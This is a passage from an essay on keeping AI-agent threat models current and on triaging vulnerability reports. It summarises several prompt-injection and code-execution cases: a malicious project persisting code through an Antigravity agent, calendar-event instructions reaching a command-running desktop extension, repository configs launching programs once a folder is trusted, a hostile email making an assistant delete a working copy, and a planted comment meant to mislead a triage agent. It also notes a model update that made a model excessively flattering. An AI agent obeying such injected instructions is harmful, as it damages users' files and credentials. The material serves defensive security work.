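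Some projects already do parts of this. Groovy checks its build dependencies against a stored verification file and publishes signed releases and, for each module, a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components). An agent's maker would have to add the prompt, the tool definitions and the model to such a list. Magpie's maintainers require a commit identifier or a SHA-512 hash for each third-party source of skills.

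A matching hash establishes only that the user has the file the makers tested, not that they tested it well.

### Models and tools that change by themselves

The last line of the manifest is the weakest because the assistant's makers can record only the provider's name for the model. They have never seen its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The provider can change the model without changing the name, and every hash in the manifest will still match. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, found that the model had become excessively flattering, and reversed the update within days.

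Some providers offer dated model snapshots as well as names that always point to a recent version. A maker who needs a fixed model should choose a snapshot, but still has to trust the provider not to change it or the filters around it. The binding to that model also ends when the provider retires the snapshot. Using an open-weight model and hashing its weights file avoids this reliance on the provider, but the maker then has to run the model.

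Remote tools have the same weakness. Two of Magpie's tool servers, one for mail archives and one for information about Apache projects, are unpinned, so the Magpie commit doesn't determine which server code a user runs. The maintainers do pin Python packages, and for the tools that isolate the agent they also wait seven days before adopting a release, which gives other people time to notice if it's malicious.

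A harness can store a hash of a remote tool's definition and refuse to use the tool if the definition changes. This catches a new parameter or a rewritten description, but not a server that keeps the same definition and starts copying requests to somebody else.

The harness may itself come from another company and change in the same way, as Claude Code did when Anthropic replaced its default permission mode.

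### Guarantees after a change of model

Whether a guarantee survives a new model depends on what enforces it.

| Claim | What enforces it | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant connects only to listed hosts | The sandbox and harness | Stands |
| Magpie's vetted-ops runs only operations from a fixed catalogue | Ordinary code outside the sandbox | Stands |
| Changes by a Magpie skill wait for confirmation | The harness's prompts | Stands as far as the prompts enforce it, though a change of harness reopens it |
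| A project's custom settings cannot weaken Magpie's safety rules | The model's reading of those rules | Needs new evidence |
| A named model resisted a stated share of attacks | The model's training | Applies only to the old model |

The same division applies to a new system prompt. If a guarantee depends on how the model responds to its instructions, evidence gathered under the old instructions no longer supports it.

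A guarantee can stand while the danger to users grows. If a more capable model finds a hole that has been in the sandbox since the first release, the guarantee was already false, and the new model only made the failure more likely. The provider might also add a web search that runs on its own servers. The assistant would still connect only to listed hosts, but text from a private file could end up in a search query that the provider sends elsewhere. The makers' disclaimer about what the provider does with files covers this, but a maintainer who read it before the search existed might reasonably want to reconsider.

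After considering these cases, the assistant's makers realize they defined their guarantee too narrowly. Its version field covers release 1.0 "with the model, settings and tool versions that ship with it". Taken literally, the guarantee would lapse as soon as the provider updated the model, even though the control doesn't depend on the model. They extend the guarantee to any model that the listed provider serves. They still record the model's name in the manifest, because anyone who measures how often the assistant follows instructions in hostile mail will need it.

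### Revision triggers

A revision trigger is an event, named in advance, that obliges the maker to review the threat model. Apache Magpie's maintainers revise theirs when:

- a new family of skills, tool adapter, enforcement component or installation method ships;
- a component changes what it runs outside the sandbox or what it trusts;
- the shipped settings, or the registry of models approved for private mail, change;
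- a report exposes a gap in the threat model;
- someone has closed a report by relying on a claim tagged as inferred or as an assumption;
- a quarterly attack exercise or a pre-release audit takes place.

This is a good list for changes that the project makes itself, but it omits new versions of an already approved model, new releases of the harness and updates to an unpinned tool server. Any of these can change the agent without a commit in Magpie's repository, so nobody would propose or review the change. The maintainers could add all three to the list and have a scheduled job check the version that each supplier reports.

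Magpie's maintainers also attach a trigger to each risk they accept. For example, they don't pin certificates, but will reconsider if somebody compromises a certificate authority that vouches for a host they use. They currently treat lists of forbidden shell commands as advisory, and will reconsider that if a harness starts to enforce them, which could lead to a stronger claim.

A project's own announcements can also reopen its threat model. The threat model for Entroping, a small command-line testing tool, excludes hosted cloud services and remote user accounts until "implementation or release claims make them real". Without such a rule, a project could advertise a feature before anyone had considered how to attack it. Before Entroping describes its core as stable, the project must also pass two named sets of checks on the release commit and review the threat model against any new parts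 of the program.

Makers can automate some of these checks. arc42's *Threat Modeling*, a page from a project on documenting software architecture, suggests confirming at each release gate that the threat model was revised after the last change to the architecture. A trivial edit would pass this test. The page also suggests comparing the entry points in the threat model with those of the deployed system, a test that is harder to pass without properly updating the model. For the assistant, a program could compare the tools in the manifest with those in the threat model and stop the release if one is missing.

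### Minor and major changes under the Common Criteria

After a trigger, the maker has to decide how much of the earlier work to repeat. The Common Criteria Development Board's (CCDB) *Assurance Continuity* (2021) gives detailed rules for this in security evaluations, covering three situations. If a change has little or no effect on the assurance from the evaluation, the developer can keep the certificate through "maintenance". If the effect is major, an independent evaluator must examine the changed product, reusing whatever earlier results still apply. If the product is unchanged but faces new attacks, the owner can request a "re-assessment".

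The 2021 document is version 2.2. According to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), Sweden's certification body now follows version 3.1, from February 2024, and still offers maintenance and re-evaluation. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* (2025) describes maintenance and re-assessment in the Japanese scheme similarly.

For maintenance, the developer reviews the earlier evidence to find what each change affects, and writes an impact analysis that identifies the certified version and describes the changes and their effects. The authority that issued the certificate then decides whether the change is minor. If so, it adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a short report on the changes.

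The size of a change doesn't determine whether it reopens a frozen version, because a one-line edit can invalidate the evidence and a large rewrite can leave it intact. A bug fix may be minor or major, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. For example, an agent developer who edits a prompt every week could call each edit minor and end the year with very different instructions.

CCDB also covers changes to components outside the certified product. Replacing the underlying hardware, if it is such a component, is probably a minor change if the interface stays the same and a major one, probably, if the interface changes too. By analogy, a new model from the same provider is a minor change for the assistant's guarantee, because the model lies outside the control and still communicates with the harness in the same way. Moving to another provider would be major, because the makers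 would have to change the list of hosts and tell users that a different company will receive their files. If a maker instead promised that its model refuses hostile instructions, the model would be the control, and every new model would be a major change.

An agent's maker should be stricter than CCDB about changed assumptions. CCDB regards such a change as likely to be minor when the product's security requirements stay the same, but a new assumption can give users a new duty, such as switching off a feature in their mail program. Users who don't hear about this duty lose the protection, so the maker should announce the change prominently even if no code has changed.

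Maintenance can generally continue for up to two years without an assessment of attacks discovered since the original certificate. That seems too long for an agent to go without new hostile testing, because Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacker can defeat an unchanged model that withstood a weaker one.

An owner who learns of a weakness through re-assessment cannot go on displaying the old certificate unchanged. If the product no longer reaches its certified resistance and the owner publishes the result, the certificate keeps its validity period but the lower level becomes public. If the owner keeps the result private, the certificate moves to an archive of invalid ones.

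### Changing a frozen document

The impact analysis determines how much to retest. The maker also needs rules for changing the text, because users and researchers may already be relying on it. These rules would suit a small project:

| Change | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| Correction of wording | Corrects the text with a dated note, provided that no event would count as a violation under only one of the two wordings |
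| Narrowed claim | Uses the narrower wording from the next version onwards and leaves the old wording with the old version |
| New or broader claim | Adds it to an existing version only if the evidence comes from that exact package |
| Failed assumption | Tells users which claims they can no longer rely on, and when they can do so again |
| Withdrawn document | Keeps the old text available, marked with the date, the affected versions and any replacement |

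A correction can be hard to tell from a narrowing. Suppose the assistant's makers replace "connect to an unlisted host" with "send a request to an unlisted host" because it reads better. A program that opened a connection and sent nothing would violate the first wording but not the second, so the edit narrows the claim and has to wait for the next version.

When a maker narrows a claim because it was false, the maker should publish a correction stating that release 1.0 does not meet its guarantee, and keep the original wording visible beneath it. Waiting for the next version would leave the false claim standing, and rewriting the claim would hide the error. The assistant's makers would have had to publish such a correction if they had found the redirect flaw after release.

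The decision to cover any model from the listed provider broadens the claim. The tests replace the model with a script, so the existing evidence already supports the broader claim. The developers can add it to release 1.0 without changing the package, by publishing a second revision of the threat model with a new manifest and keeping the first revision available.

An assumption can fail without any action by the makers. If a researcher finds that a flaw in an operating system lets sandboxed programs open connections, the assistant's conditional guarantee remains true, but users of that system have lost the protection. The makers should name the affected systems at once. Once the supplier releases a fix, the guarantee applies again to anyone who installs it.

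Digital Asset, which makes distributed-ledger software, has withdrawn its *Security properties* page. It marks the page as obsolete and "officially retracted", and warns that it does not describe the current architecture. Keeping the page online with a clear warning is better than deleting it, because people may have saved links to it or quoted it.

The company also says that nobody may use the page to identify or justify an alleged vulnerability, and that it will treat reports based on the page as invalid. This is reasonable for a mechanism that no longer exists, but the notice doesn't include a date, the affected versions or a replacement. A customer who still runs an older release can't tell whether the page ever applied to it, or which promises apply now. Withdrawing a document for future versions shouldn't cancel the company's promises about an older version that it still supports.

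### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers "products with digital elements", including software, will require many manufacturers to keep a risk assessment up to date after release. Article 13, in the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires them to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning through to maintenance. They must document the assessment and update it "as appropriate" during the support period. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, says this period is generally at least five years, but can be shorter if the product is expected to be in use for less time.

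The duties begin at different times. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) lists the dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The regulation enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including the risk assessment |

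In December 2026, manufacturers already have to report, but the duty to maintain a risk assessment doesn't apply for another year. Someone designing an agent now should plan for the second duty too, since the product may still be on sale in 2027.

The assessment must be in the technical documentation when the product goes on the market, according to Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a compliance vendor's guide. The manufacturer must then record relevant security matters, including vulnerabilities it learns about later. This resembles keeping a frozen copy and a working copy, although the law doesn't require the manufacturer to publish or freeze guarantees. The regulation's recitals on EUR-Lex call for a simplified form of the documentation for very small and small companies.

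An update can restart the process if it counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission adopted its guidance on 27 July 2026, though Orrick notes that it is not legally binding. Ordinary software updates do not usually count. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that even a security update may count if it changes the product's purpose beyond what the manufacturer foresaw, or introduces risks missing from the original assessment. An update that unexpectedly changes the product's boundaries or dependencies is one example. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which discusses the March draft, says that the law treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market. Whoever makes or commissions the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

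Giving a shell tool to an agent that could only read mail might meet this test, while replacing its model with a similar one might not. Neither result is certain, because the guidance excerpts these firms discuss concern software in general. If a manufacturer considers likely model changes in its first assessment, a later change is less likely to introduce an unforeseen risk. The manufacturer can still make narrow guarantees, because a guarantee covers only what it can promise, whereas the assessment concerns everything that might go wrong.

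According to the recitals, even a compliant product can present a significant risk, and authorities should then require the company to remove the risk or to withdraw or recall the product.

Volunteers who give the assistant away and earn nothing from it would probably not have the manufacturer's duties, but a company that sold a product based on it would. To meet those duties, the company would need much of the information in the volunteers' manifest.

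### Frozen and continuous threat models

Some practitioners object that freezing a threat model is a mistake for software that changes as often as an agent does. NHIMG, a group concerned with the security of non-human accounts, argues that a frozen list of threats cannot describe the running agent. It would reopen the threat model after any new model version, new tool connection, material change to a prompt, or change to the agent's permissions, and whenever monitoring shows unexpected behaviour. It points out that an agent's behaviour can change even if its underlying model stays the same, because the documents or memory it reads have changed.

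The security company Apiiro goes further in an announcement reproduced in Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists*. Apiiro claims that coding agents change software "every minute", so a threat model that takes days or weeks to produce is out of date before anyone reviews it. Apiiro sells a tool that generates threat models in seconds and continuously compares them with the code, and the announcement contains no measurements to support its claims. NHIMG provides none either. The basic concern is still sound, because a hosted model or an unpinned tool server can change on any day.

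The usual reply is that a fixed version and a working draft can exist together, as they do for W3C's guide to threat modelling. W3C published a dated edition in January 2026 that directs readers to the latest revision, and a later draft is available at a permanent address. Readers can cite the January text precisely and still find out what has changed.

Continuous checking also needs something fixed to check against. Apiiro's tool looks for drift between the intended design and the code. If it rewrote the intended design whenever the code changed, it would never find drift. Suppose a developer accidentally gives the assistant's shell network access. A threat model that updates itself might add a new data flow to the diagram, when the useful response is to report that release 1.1 would break a guarantee made for release 1.0.

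The reply works less well when users assemble the agent themselves. If a company adds tools every day, the maker's frozen threat model may describe only a small part of what the company runs. The maker can still guarantee that part, but the company needs its own threat model for the rest. Constant review also has drawbacks, as NHIMG acknowledges. One of its triggers for review is an update to the agent's sources of knowledge. For an assistant that reads mail, every new message might count as an update, and a team that had to do a review each time would soon stop doing reviews.

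The assistant's makers include the mailbox in the stated threat, so their guarantee already allows for any message. New mail therefore requires no review, but a new tool does. They ship the frozen threat model inside the package and keep the working draft in the repository. The frozen copy has a link at the top to a page listing every correction, which the makers can update without changing the copy.

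## Handling vulnerability reports after release

After a release, people will report ways to break the software, and the developer has to decide which reports describe defects. If the developer has published the threat model and the rules for applying it, a reporter who disagrees can check the decision.

Apache Magpie's maintainers have published rules for handling vulnerability reports. The person handling a report starts by identifying the component, the inputs the attacker controls and the kind of attacker the report assumes. They then go through nine rules in order and stop at the first that fits.

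| Rule | What the report involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An exact match with a known non-finding (a recorded false alarm) | Close |
| 2 | An unsupported component | Close |
| 3 | An unsupported configuration | Close |
| 4 | A failure in a dependency that Magpie uses as documented | Close |
| 5 | An attacker who controls a trusted input | Close |
| 6 | An attacker with an excluded capability | Close |
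| 7 | A disclaimed property | Close |
| 8 | A violated claim | Accept as valid, or as hardening if it concerns a misuse that is easy to prevent |
| 9 | None of these | Escalate as "MODEL-GAP" |

The seven rules for closing a report come before the only rule for accepting one. If a report fits both a disclaimer and a claim, the disclaimer takes precedence, so a disclaimer that is slightly too broad cancels part of a guarantee. As a safeguard, maintainers can close a report only based on a statement that a maintainer wrote or confirmed.

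The list of known non-findings, currently empty, comes first, so a bad entry would override everything else. The maintainers expect that someone whose report they rejected might plant a comment such as "the team agreed this is by design" to mislead the agent that helps update the list. Every new entry must therefore cite a statement already in the threat model. The maintainers also don't allow entries that dismiss reports for lacking a working demonstration, which makes sense because a poorly written report can still describe a real flaw.

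### The same flaw in two adapters

In the maintainers' example, a reporter finds that Magpie's GitLab adapter follows a redirect to another host and sends the user's access token there. The adapter is supported, network attackers are part of the threat model, and no disclaimer applies, so the report reaches rule 8. The maintainers promise that eight named tools, including this adapter, will not forward credentials when a redirect leads to a different site. They would accept the report and rate it critical.

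If the reporter found the same flaw in an adapter outside those eight, no claim would cover it, though the user would still lose the token. The maintainers would then handle the report under rule 9. If they instead closed every report that didn't violate a claim, they could avoid work by claiming less.

### Reports that fit no rule

MODEL-GAP means that the threat model does not settle the report, so the maintainers have to make a decision and revise the document.

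One such gap is in a Magpie tool that sends proposed changes to other AI models for review. The maintainers promise that the prompt sent to a reviewer contains only what the project is about to publish. They disclaim any control over what the reviewer reads in the folder it receives. But some reviewers can also read files outside that folder. If somebody reported this, neither the promise nor the disclaimer would apply, because the promise covers only the prompt and the disclaimer covers only the folder. The maintainers would have to confine the reviewers or extend the disclaimer.

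Apache Groovy's maintainers also use MODEL-GAP, updating the threat model and then reassessing the report. This could be unfair if the update adds a disclaimer that they then use to close the report that prompted it. With a frozen version, they should acknowledge that the original text neither promised nor disclaimed the protection, and apply the new disclaimer only from the next version. They may still need to fix the flaw in the old version, because it can be serious even if it breaks no promise.

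A month after release, the makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant receive a report that a hostile email made it delete the maintainer's working copy of the repository, including a day of unsaved changes. The frozen guarantee held because the assistant connected to no unlisted host, but the disclaimers covered only private text and did not mention lost files. The makers publish a dated warning for release 1.0, and in release 1.1 they give the assistant a disposable copy of the repository to work in.

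As another safeguard, Groovy's maintainers apply their exclusions only "by default". They still assess each report for surprising behaviour, where a developer who followed the documented secure practices would still be caught out. If they find any, they can accept a report that an exclusion would otherwise have closed. This makes their decisions less predictable than Magpie's, but it reduces the damage a badly worded exclusion can do.

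### Scanners that read the exclusions

AI-assisted scanners now apply these rules too. *not a security issue* describes scans of curl's code in which the scanners read the project's list of exclusions and used it to sort their results. One scanner crashed curl with a configuration file of 150,000 lines but filed the crash as an ordinary bug, because curl's maintainers exclude attacks in which the victim has to run curl with an attacker's settings. The scans seemed to produce fewer irrelevant results than comparable scans of projects without a written policy, though this was the author's impression, not a measurement.

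Letting scanners discard excluded findings saves maintainers time, but it also makes an overly broad exclusion more harmful. A person who reads a report may notice that the exclusion gives an absurd result, but no one will see the problem if a scanner has already discarded the finding. Apache Groovy's maintainers therefore tell scanners to mark ambiguous findings as MODEL-GAP, so that a person decides.

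### Replaying a project's past reports

Apache Magpie's maintainers found the three overly broad entries in their draft by applying its rules to about 40 items from the project's history, including issues, code changes and alerts from the CodeQL code scanner. They routed the items "blind", presumably without looking at how the project had originally handled them. The table shows, for each entry, the problem that the project had fixed but the entry would have led them to dismiss.

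| Exclusion in the draft | Problem it would have dismissed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for developing the framework are unsupported | A test runner followed links out of the sandbox | The tools are supported for Magpie's own contributors |
| The harness's deny rules are only advisory | Rules meant to stop the agent from writing to certain files had no effect | Only the rules for shell commands are advisory |
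| The limits on each caller of vetted-ops are not a security boundary | The agent could edit the policy file that controls vetted-ops | The exclusion no longer covers the policy file |

Reviewers then found two more exclusions that were too broad, and the maintainers narrowed both. One disclaimed the container gateway as a security boundary, but its wording also covered the filter that keeps one project from seeing or controlling another's containers. The other, the rule on failing dependencies, could have let the maintainers close a report that a malicious package had escaped Magpie's containment, even though they claim to contain such packages.

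The replay can reveal exclusions that contradict past decisions. It can also reveal missing claims, since a problem that the project fixed should normally violate a claim. Repeating the replay takes little effort. The maintainers ran it again after their November revision, and none of the fixed problems led to a closed report.

That clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainers had already changed the draft to fit the same items. A fairer test would use reports they had not seen while writing the draft. The replay also missed the two mistaken exclusions that only reviewers caught.

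A project's own history is also a limited sample, because it contains only the problems that somebody looked for, found and reported. Magpie has published no security advisories, so the sample includes none of the serious, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that an older project would have. Six of the items concern one component, agent-guard, which failed to recognise certain ways of writing a command. The replay will not reveal any reports that the project wrongly rejected, because the maintainers check only the problems they fixed.

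The replay also tests only whether the threat model wrongly closes valid reports. A threat model that never closed any report would pass, but it would be useless for sorting reports. To test whether the threat model closes invalid reports, the maintainers would need a set of reports they had rightly rejected. Their sample has few of these, mostly questions of process and documentation.

The assistant's makers have almost no past vulnerability reports of their own to replay, but they could use published reports about similar products. Disputed reports would be especially useful because they test the wording of exclusions.

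### Three rejected reports

In three disputes from 2025 and 2026, security companies reported ways to run an attacker's code through an agent, and the agents' makers declined, either at first or in the end, to treat the reports as vulnerabilities. The security companies sell security products and so benefit when a flaw sounds serious, while the makers benefit when it sounds minor.

Google released Antigravity, a coding tool with a built-in agent, on 18 November 2025. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reports that a malicious project could make the agent install code that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled it. Mindgard told Google the day after the release. Google closed the report within about two days as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", explaining that it already knew about the issue and linking to a public page of known issues.

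The second dispute concerns Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's desktop assistant use other programs. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how instructions in a calendar event could reach an extension that runs commands on the user's computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

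In 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that four coding agents would start programs specified in a repository as soon as the user agreed to trust its folder. Adversa AI says that Anthropic, which makes one of the four, Claude Code, declined its report because accepting the folder counts as consent to everything in the project's configuration. Adversa AI accepts that boundary but argues that the dialog does not show users what they are consenting to.

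#### Whether the exclusion came first

Google published its exclusions shortly before it closed Mindgard's report. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google began documenting the issues only after researchers had started to report them. Google later broadened the entry on data leaks without telling Mindgard, which noticed the change on 25 November.

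Google's published text also didn't clearly cover the report. It listed code execution as a known issue when users let the agent run commands automatically, but asked for reports of cases where that setting was off. Mindgard's attack worked with the setting off. Mindgard's argument that the flaw isn't prompt injection is less convincing. It says the agent was following a project's rules file as designed, but an attacker wrote those rules.

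In the dispute over desktop extensions, neither LayerX nor Infosecurity Magazine cites a published threat model containing the exclusion. Anthropic may well have been describing a policy it already had, but a user who read only these accounts could not confirm that.

The trust dialog gave Claude Code's users some notice. Adversa AI reports that an earlier version warned about programs that the project could start and let users disable them. From version 2.1, the dialog asked more generally whether the user trusted the project, and stated that Claude Code could "read, edit, and execute files here". However, the programs could reach any file that the user could. Anthropic may have drawn a consistent boundary, but it gave users less information about what trusting a project allowed.

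#### Whether users could meet the assumption

Antigravity's users could refuse to trust a project, but according to Mindgard the agent then never finished loading. They could protect themselves only by going without the agent, which was why they had installed the product. The stricter settings Mindgard tried did not prevent the attack. A maker can reasonably ask users to be selective about which projects they trust, but few people can inspect every file in a project before opening it.

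Anthropic's assumption about desktop extensions is easier to meet, because a user can keep the prompts on or avoid extensions that run commands. But people install and approve extensions one at a time, while the danger comes from combining them. Someone who considers a calendar reader harmless and a command runner useful may not realise that together they let a stranger's invitation run code. Roy Paz of LayerX told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each layer.

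A developer at a keyboard can refuse Claude Code's trust dialog, though Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that such dialogs mostly default to "yes". On automated build servers, no dialog appears, so Adversa AI points out that a stranger's proposed change could start a program without anyone agreeing to it. User consent therefore cannot justify an exclusion from the threat model on these servers. The company that runs the server could decide not to use the agent on strangers' changes, but Anthropic would need to state that as a separate assumption.

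#### Whether the maker changed the product

Google reopened Mindgard's report late on 25 November, after Mindgard had published its findings, and filed a bug with the product team. This reversed Google's earlier refusal but did not show that the flaw had been fixed. When LayerX published in February 2026, it believed the extension flaw was still unfixed.

Anthropic made no change in response to TrustFall, but it had fixed three related flaws in the preceding six months. Adversa AI takes these fixes as evidence that Anthropic keeps patching single settings without addressing their common cause, which is that a repository can supply its own permissions. But two of the three flaws let a repository act before the trust dialog appeared or skip it, so fixing them also fits Anthropic's position that the dialog is the boundary. That explains why Anthropic accepted those reports and rejected TrustFall,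 though the dialog remains unclear.

Apache Groovy's question about surprising behaviour would help in all three cases. A user who turned off automatic commands in Antigravity would be surprised if an attacker's code ran anyway. A Claude Code user who had read that it could execute files "here" would be surprised to lose a password from another folder. The extension case is less clear because Anthropic says the victim had turned the prompts off, so much depends on how plainly the product explained the risk at the time.

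### The case for publishing threat models

Some of these arguments would have been shorter if everyone had started from the same dated threat model. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that makers should routinely publish their threat models, and that many could do so with little extra work because they already have internal ones.

Supporters of publishing threat models mainly argue that buyers otherwise have to guess which attacks a product's designers considered. A company that installs a closed-source product cannot check, and even with the source code it would have to reconstruct decisions that the designers may never have written down. With a published threat model, the company can find out, for example, whether a component checks its own input or needs an added check. The buyer and the maker also have something specific to discuss when their ideas of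 "secure" differ.

Makers also benefit from publishing their threat models. When Apple and Google designed their system for notifying people of exposure to COVID-19, many critics objected to designs they had only imagined. Kohnfelder and Shostack believe that publishing the risks and mitigations eased some of those fears. Sharing a threat model under a confidentiality agreement brings some of the same benefits, but buyers can't easily compare products before negotiating, and the maker misses out on wide public review.

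This position paper leaves testing the claimed benefits to future research. Its examples come mostly from organisations that chose to publish, which may have had stronger designs to begin with.

#### Whether publication helps attackers

Kohnfelder and Shostack concede that publishing a threat model, like any documentation, can help attackers a little, but they expect it to help everyone else much more. They argue that if a description of the design is dangerous, the product probably has a vulnerability that its maker should fix. They also appeal to the old principle of open design, under which a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

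They add that determined attackers do their own analysis, and give the example of Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached Iran's secret nuclear facility at Natanz. Stuxnet shows that secrecy can fail against a very capable attacker. It is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, who may move on to another target if they have to do the analysis themselves.

An attacker who reads the assistant's published guarantee learns little that its makers haven't already allowed for. Publishing the properties they don't guarantee is riskier, because makers cannot simply fix prompt injection. For example, the assistant's makers have told everyone, including attackers, that a hostile email can put private text into a mailbox search. They accept this risk because maintainers will turn the search off only if they know that it can leak.

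Makers can reduce this drawback by choosing what to publish and when. Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend removing staff names, links to internal bug reports and trade secrets. They would keep fully mitigated threats, since readers otherwise can't tell whether anyone considered them. A maker that published only the sentence "All threats discovered in threat modeling have been fully mitigated" would give buyers nothing to check and might face a charge of deception.

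When Apache Magpie's maintainers update their public threat model from private reports, they postpone any entry that would have to describe an unfixed vulnerability. Withholding these entries is sensible as long as it is temporary. If a maker hid a permanent weakness this way, users would keep relying on a protection they don't have.

#### Whether publication excuses the maker

Makers might also use a published threat model to disclaim responsibility. They could list every difficult attack as out of scope, then close each report with a link to the threat model. Google's first reply to Mindgard shows how this can happen.

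But a maker can reject reports just as easily with a private threat model, and then nobody outside can check the grounds. If the threat model is public, a researcher can quote the exclusion, point out that it doesn't fit the report, and show whether the maker has changed it. Mindgard could do all of this because Google's page was public. Buyers can also read the exclusions before they choose a product. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest that buyers treat the omission of an obvious threat as a possible sign that the maker has invested too little in security.

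This reply assumes that buyers have alternatives. If every coding agent treats one click as consent to run a project's programs, as Adversa AI found with the four it tested, a buyer who objects has few other products to choose from. Publication then makes the gap visible but gives no one a strong reason to close it.
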